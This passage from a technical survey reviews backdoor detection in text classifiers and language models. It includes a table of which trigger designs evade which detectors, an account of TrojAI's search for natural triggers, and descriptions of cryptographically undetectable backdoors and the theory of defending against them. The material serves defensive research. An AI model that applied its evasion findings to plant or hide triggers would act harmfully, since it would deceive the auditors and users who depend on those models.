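|---|---|---|---|
| CLIBE | Only for choosing settings | Weights and related texts | Needs a short list of labels, or a way to score the behaviour |
| Functional attribution | Not needed | Weights, gradients and trusted examples | None in the method, but the examples must represent normal use |
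| Activation matching | Needed, and works much better from the same model family | Activations, ordinary prompts and prompts related to the trigger | None |
| Weight comparison | The exact base model | Weights and someone to interpret the words | None |

### Which designs hide which signs

In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment included the trigger design, and "argued" means that the entry is inferred only from how the detector works.

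| Trigger design | Odd wording | Tie to one label or answer | Control over the output | Signs learned from example models | Recovered trigger or answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in one position or class | Argued: ONION still finds odd words | Argued: z-scores still work if there is one target | Argued: STRIP-ViTA may disturb the condition | Tested: TABDet, on a mixture of Round 9 triggers | Tested: TrojAI teams, on the same kind of mixture |
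| Needs several parts | Tested: ONION stops many attacks with two odd words but misses ordinary words | Tested: CUBE removes 9 of 55 examples | Argued: STRIP-ViTA usually removes a part | Argued: TABDet's list misses most combinations | Argued: word-by-word search gets no sign of partial success |
| Spread over a conversation | Argued: ONION misses ordinary words in separate messages | Argued: counts within single messages miss the combination | Argued: STRIP-ViTA needs the whole conversation | Argued: TABDet inserts phrases into single texts | Argued: BAIT can ignore the trigger if the answer is fixed |
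| Inserted text that varies | Argued: ONION finds no single odd word | Argued: z-scores have no shared word to count | Argued: STRIP-ViTA breaks up the continuation | Argued: TABDet's short phrases don't imitate it | Tested: PICCOLO catches 45% and DBS 59% |
| Style, syntax or emotion | Tested: ONION fails on emotion | Tested: CUBE misses emotion, but z-scores for sentence structure catch syntax | Tested: ConfGuard catches style and syntax if the answer is long and fixed | Argued: TABDet's phrases don't change the style | Tested: PICCOLO and DBS catch 17% to 32% |
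| Topic or named person | Argued: ONION finds nothing odd | Argued: varied wording weakens z-scores | Argued: ConfGuard misses varied answers | Argued: TABDet works only if its list touches the topic | Tested: the search by Hughes and colleagues finds related names |

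## Whether a planted trigger can be told from a natural one

Suppose two classifiers label every film review containing the phrase "a night to remember" as positive. An attacker added 100 positive reviews with that phrase to the first classifier's training data. The second classifier's training data included 100 positive reviews by people who had won free tickets from a cinema chain. The chain had asked the winners to quote the phrase, which was its slogan, but it did not mean to influence a classifier.

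If the attacker had copied Dai and Chen's method, the 100 reviews would be negative texts with "positive" labels, and a careful reader could spot them. But an attacker can also add the phrase only to reviews that are already positive. The two training files could then be identical, and the same training run would produce identical models, so no test of the data or the model could tell them apart. The only evidence would be who posted the reviews and why.

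When a trigger makes a classifier label a complaint as praise, the person who complained is equally badly served whether the trigger was planted or natural. The cause still matters, because an attacker who planted one trigger may have planted others.

### Why every detector has to assume something

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. Their argument is about images:

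1. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follow a known kind of distribution and an adversary chooses the rest.
2. The guarantees in that field depend on knowing what honest data look like, for example that they are roughly Gaussian. Nobody has such a description for images.
3. An attacker can use a feature that already occurs in honest data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat".
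4. Some features have this power without an attacker. A tennis ball can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball" whatever else is in the picture, and antlers push another classifier towards "deer".
5. Without assumptions, a detector therefore has no basis for flagging the hats and sparing the antlers.

The second premise is weaker for text because a language model, which ONION uses, roughly describes honest writing. But it describes how likely a text is, not which label the text should have. The conclusion is also only that a detector works no further than its assumption holds, not that backdoors are undetectable. For example, "cf" is easy to find because honest reviewers rarely write it.

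The signs in earlier sections all depend on assumptions of this kind:

| Sign | Assumption | Honest case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd wording | Honest text reads more naturally than a trigger | A rare name or slang |
| Tie to one label | Honest phrases are less lopsided | The cinema's slogan |
| Control over the output | No honest word outweighs the rest of the text | An insult in a hate-speech classifier |
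| Unusual confidence | Only planted answers are so predictable | A memorised software licence |
| Resemblance to example models | New models are like those in the collection | A clean model trained on unusual data |
| A recovered trigger | Only a planted phrase changes nearly every answer | Any strong natural trigger |
| Difference from a clean model | Honest fine-tuning would not produce the difference | A shortcut in honest fine-tuning data |

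Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that they tie to the attack's success, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

where *g*(*k*) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly *k* other examples that have it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the label in the data. As a made-up example, if an eleventh review with the slogan raises the average margin from 2.0 to 2.3, the slogan's strength at *k* = 10 is 0.3. One more review containing the word "film" might raise the margin by only 0.001.

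One argument for flagging the strongest feature in a dataset is that if another feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's choice instead. This is a good argument that the strongest feature is dangerous, but it doesn't help to tell whether an attacker planted it. Every dataset has a strongest feature, so on clean data the method would flag honest examples.

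### Natural triggers in text, and TrojAI's search for them

A natural trigger is a word or phrase that changes a model's output as a backdoor trigger would, though nobody planted it. The detector in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) found every planted trigger in 12 settings and flagged nothing else in 11 of them. In the other, which used a hate-speech dataset, it also flagged three sexist insults that were natural triggers. The usual scoring counts these as false alarms, but a classifier that relies so heavily on one word may also label a post as hateful when it quotes the insult to criticise it.

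Natural triggers also seem to be common in image models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor, and compares them to vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the TrojAI programme. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may contain a backdoor or may be badly trained. To make these cases easier to tell apart, the organisers tried to build models that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. This made it easier to test whether detectors find planted triggers, but probably also removed some of the natural triggers found in public models.

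To look for natural triggers, the organisers listed the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. The text rounds had these numbers:

| Round | Task | Clean models | Misjudged by at least half the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 252 | 36 (14%) |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 240 | 16 (7%) |
| May 2021 | Entities | 192 | 8 (4%) |
| September 2021 | Questions | 180 | 7 (4%) |
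| January 2022 (Round 9) | All three | 216 | 22 (10%) |

These models are only suspected of having natural triggers. If four detectors each wrongly flagged 15% of clean models, independently, about 11% of clean models would be flagged by at least two of them. Ordinary detector errors could therefore produce numbers like these even if none of the models had a natural trigger.

The organisers also compared the suspects' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In the March 2021 round, half of the suspects had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of the round's 11 datasets. Those reviews may contain misleading shortcuts, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on them. In some rounds, the suspects had also received more adversarial training (training on inputs designed to cause mistakes). These findings did not confirm a natural trigger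 in any text model.

The direct search was on images. In a round with traffic signs, Reese and colleagues optimised small patches to make a classifier mistake one sign for another. The patches that most resembled planted triggers covered 5% to 15% of the sign. After the researchers excluded patches whose effects overlapped with those of a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining patch of this size worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. The researchers conclude that optimised patches and planted triggers are effectively different classes of attack.

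That gap exists partly because TrojAI excluded unreliable backdoors. An attacker could accept a 60% success rate, which is well within the range for natural triggers. The gap can also shrink when a scanner recovers a trigger imperfectly. In object detection, the Purdue team often recovered planted triggers in a form that worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while natural patches could exceed 50%, so the team had to add the model's confidence as a second test.

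TrojAI's final report has a chapter on natural trojans in large language models, but the chapter's experiments use planted triggers. They measure how much attention poisoned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 place on triggers such as "CalatheaOrnata" and "seriously". In a test with five prompts per trigger, the Gemma models placed more attention on their own triggers than a clean model did. Nobody searched for natural triggers, so TrojAI has no estimate of how common or strong they are in language models.

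The report is also inconsistent about false alarms. Its conclusions say that natural vulnerabilities often caused them, but the experiments chapter reports no sign that natural vulnerabilities distorted the scores, and leaves testing whether more vulnerable models cause more false alarms to future work. The chapter is more reliable on this point, since none of its experiments measured whether natural vulnerabilities cause false alarms.

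### Comparing a trigger with the difference between classes

One of the Purdue team's methods, Ex-Ray, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones in image classifiers. It works on a trigger that another scanner has already found:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons that separates two classes, so that swapping their activations between examples of the two classes also swaps the model's answers.
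2. Find the corresponding set for examples of one class with and without the trigger.
3. If the two sets overlap substantially, treat the trigger as natural.

Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%. It is based on the idea that a natural trigger uses the same features that normally distinguish the classes. In a text version, "magnificent" would probably activate the neurons that separate praise from criticism, while "cf" would activate others.

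Ex-Ray tests whether a trigger resembles the normal difference between classes, which doesn't reveal whether an attacker put it there. A model that learned the slogan as a shortcut might process it quite differently from ordinary praise, and Ex-Ray would then classify it as planted. An attacker who chose "magnificent" as the trigger might go undetected. The curvature test by Hughes and colleagues has a similar gap, because they compared planted triggers with jailbreak strings and not with shortcuts learned from honest data.

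### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In the slogan example, the attacker's data match the honest data by coincidence. An attacker can also use cryptography to produce the same effect on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the model to approve any application by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

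A backdoor is called "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling whether a given model came from honest training or from the attacker's procedure. Both procedures involve random choices, so each can produce many different models. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

In the black-box version, the detector can query the model but not look inside. The attacker adds a routine that treats part of every input as a possible digital signature and checks it. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's answer. Finding an input that sets off the backdoor would mean forging a signature. This works for any classifier if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. An auditor who can read the code might notice the routine but still couldn't find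 a working trigger.

In the white-box version, the detector has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that this is a strictly stronger guarantee, since a detector with full access can also run every black-box test. The main construction applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer and compute

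answer = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)) )

The training procedure draws the *g*ᵢ at random and learns only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker instead draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If two terms of the sum are 0.8 and −0.3, they become about −0.8 and 0.3, so their total changes from 0.5 to about −0.5 and the answer flips.

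Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem. In both, the attacker can use exactly the data and training algorithm the client asked for and tamper only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any other input.

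*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what a clean model looks like, and trained transformers have no comparable definition. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the result to language models, but their work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a different construction, which builds cryptographic functions into a transformer. No efficient search can find its trigger, even with full access to the weights, but the construction doesn't fully hide that the model has a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies statistical rather than computational undetectability.

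### When a defender can win

A defender who sees the triggered input has an extra piece of evidence. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger, *x*\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\* but differs on at most a share *ε* of inputs overall.
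4. The defender gets either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look the same. Suppose every allowed function answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, *f* could be the function that answers 1 on it, and *f*\* a function that answers 1 on some other input, so the backdoor would remove the exception at the trigger. The defender would see a function that answers 1 on one input, together with a different input. The honest case nearly always looks like this too, so, as with the slogan, the defender would need to know which function came first to tell the cases apart.

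With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is about

max(½, 1 − *c* · *d* · *ε*)

where *c* stays between two fixed constants and *d* is the VC dimension of the allowed functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which these functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If *c* is 1, *d* is 1,000 and *ε* is one in a million, the defender is right 99.9% of the time. If *ε* is one in 1,000, the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing.

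The defence repeatedly learns a simpler function from samples of the suspect model's outputs. If most of the learned functions disagree with the suspect model on the given input, the defender raises an alarm. The method works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs makes the suspect model unusual among the functions that fit the samples.

The result is different when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general polynomial-size circuits.

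Neither set of proofs settles the case of ordinary words inserted into a transformer's training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning probably isn't undetectable in their sense, because existing methods can pick up its statistical traces. In the game, the trigger is one complete input drawn at random from the normal distribution. A real attacker has the advantage of choosing the trigger word, but has to use it in many texts, which helps the defender. A large transformer can also fit so many arbitrary patterns that its VC dimension is probably enormous, in which case the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs. The proofs therefore don't explain why a filter misses "pls", and they are consistent with a filter catching "cf".

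### What should count as a hit

If a detector should find only planted triggers, the three insults in the hate-speech data are false positives. One reason to take this view is that a natural trigger calls for better training data, while a planted one is a reason to distrust the supplier and everything else it delivered. The danger can differ too, since anyone can discover and exploit a natural weakness, but only someone with the key can use a well-designed backdoor. A scanner that counted every influential phrase could also flag almost any sentiment classifier because of words like "magnificent", and its alarms would then be of little use.

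One reason to count any phrase with such power over the output as a trigger is that an attacker who discovers it can use it just as well as one who planted it. Reese and colleagues give an example from satellite images, in which a classifier learns to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could then build a pitch on a military base to disguise it. An auditor can also measure a phrase's power over the output by inserting it, whereas the attacker's intention may have left no trace in the model.

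The broader definition is better for deciding whether to use a model, as long as it covers only phrases that have more influence than the task justifies. "Magnificent" should influence the verdict on a film review, but it shouldn't reverse the verdict when the rest of the review is scathing. Applying this restriction requires knowledge of the task, which a task-agnostic detector lacks. Accusing a supplier of sabotage requires the narrower definition, and meeting it takes evidence about who handled the data and the model.

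The choice of definition changes how useful a scanner appears. In the earlier repository example, only 1.8% of the alarms pointed to planted backdoors. If a fifth of the false alarms pointed to natural phrases with an unjustified effect on the model's output, about 21% of all alarms would reveal a real fault. A benchmark that labels every unpoisoned model "clean" would count those findings as mistakes, so benchmark designers should test the phrases that detectors report before scoring them as false alarms.
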